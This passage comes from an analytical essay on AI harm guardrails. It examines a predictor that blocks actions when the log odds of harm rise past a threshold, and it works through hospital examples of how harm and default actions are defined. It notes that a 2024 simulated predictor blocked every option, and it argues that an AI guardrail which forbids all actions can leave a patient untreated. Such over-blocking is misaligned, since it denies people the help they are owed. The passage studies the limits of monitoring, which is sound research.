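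The 2024 paper notes a similar problem with records. As long as the records are accurate, a theory in which H means "harm occurred" fits the data as well as one in which H means "somebody recorded harm".

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, July 2026) presents a newer design, in which a predictor is trained to distinguish facts from what people say. The predictor treats "torture is wrong" as a report that a particular person said so, and that report is either true or false, whatever the status of the moral claim. The paper offers no guarantee that the predictor will converge on moral truth. Such a predictor could estimate whether a patient will die, or whether most doctors would call a treatment negligent, but a designer would still have to decide whether either estimate is the right test for harm.

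The design also contains a default, which is abstaining. It compares the odds of H if the system acts with the odds if it abstains, and it blocks the action if the log odds rise by more than a threshold. If a hospital used this test and abstaining meant giving no treatment, both treatments would pass when H is "the patient dies", because they reduce the risk of death from 50% to 20%. But if H is "the patient dies but would have lived untreated", its probability is 0 for abstaining, 0 for treatment 1 and 0.1 for treatment 2, so any threshold would block treatment 2. This second definition of H includes a default action, so it raises the same dispute about which default to use.

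Comparing odds is also a choice about values. Raising a risk from one in a million to three in a million increases the logarithm of the odds by 1.10, while raising it from 50% to 70% increases it by 0.85. A threshold of 1 would block the first increase and allow the second, which is far larger in absolute terms. This may suit a system meant to prevent rare catastrophes, but it would be a strange rule for a hospital.

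Bengio and colleagues argue that their training method is unlikely to produce a predictor that systematically hides a given harm. Their argument does not address a wrong choice of H, which even a perfectly honest predictor would not correct. Even the right H might be impossible to enforce exactly. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that if a language model can produce any finite text, no program can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one unless an algorithm can decide which outputs are forbidden. For some precisely defined policies, no such algorithm exists.

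### Acting when defaults disagree

An evaluator who cannot settle on one default could allow an action only if no plausible default makes it seriously harmful. This applies the predictor's pessimism about theories of the world to defaults as well, and it requires agreement only on which defaults are plausible. If the default is a utility d, agreement on its upper limit is enough, because harm never falls as d rises.

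But the most demanding default does not always lead to the most cautious action. Suppose the plausible values of d for the patient on medication run from 0.5 to 1, surgery carries a 15% risk of death, and the evaluator forbids any expected harm above 0.1. With d at 1, medication causes an expected harm of 0.5 × 0.85 = 0.425, because surgery would probably have cured him. Surgery causes an expected harm of only 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.075. The rule therefore allows surgery despite the risk of death but forbids medication, the safe option.

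When the defaults are actions, a rule that limits each option's largest expected harm across the plausible defaults may forbid every option. Suppose no treatment, treatment 1 and treatment 2 are all plausible defaults, and the largest expected harm is 0.40 for no treatment and 0.16 for each treatment. A limit of 0.2 allows both treatments, but a limit of 0.1 forbids all three options, including no treatment.

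In the 2024 simulation, the run ended when the predictor had blocked every option. A hospital cannot end the case this way, because a patient whose doctors are forbidden to do anything gets no treatment, which is the worst of the three options by this measure. The 2026 design allows for a safe fallback when the system abstains, but someone still has to choose it. The evaluator could instead pick the option whose largest harm is smallest, which here means either treatment. But comparing amounts of harm requires the utility scale that a yes-or-no test was supposed to make unnecessary.
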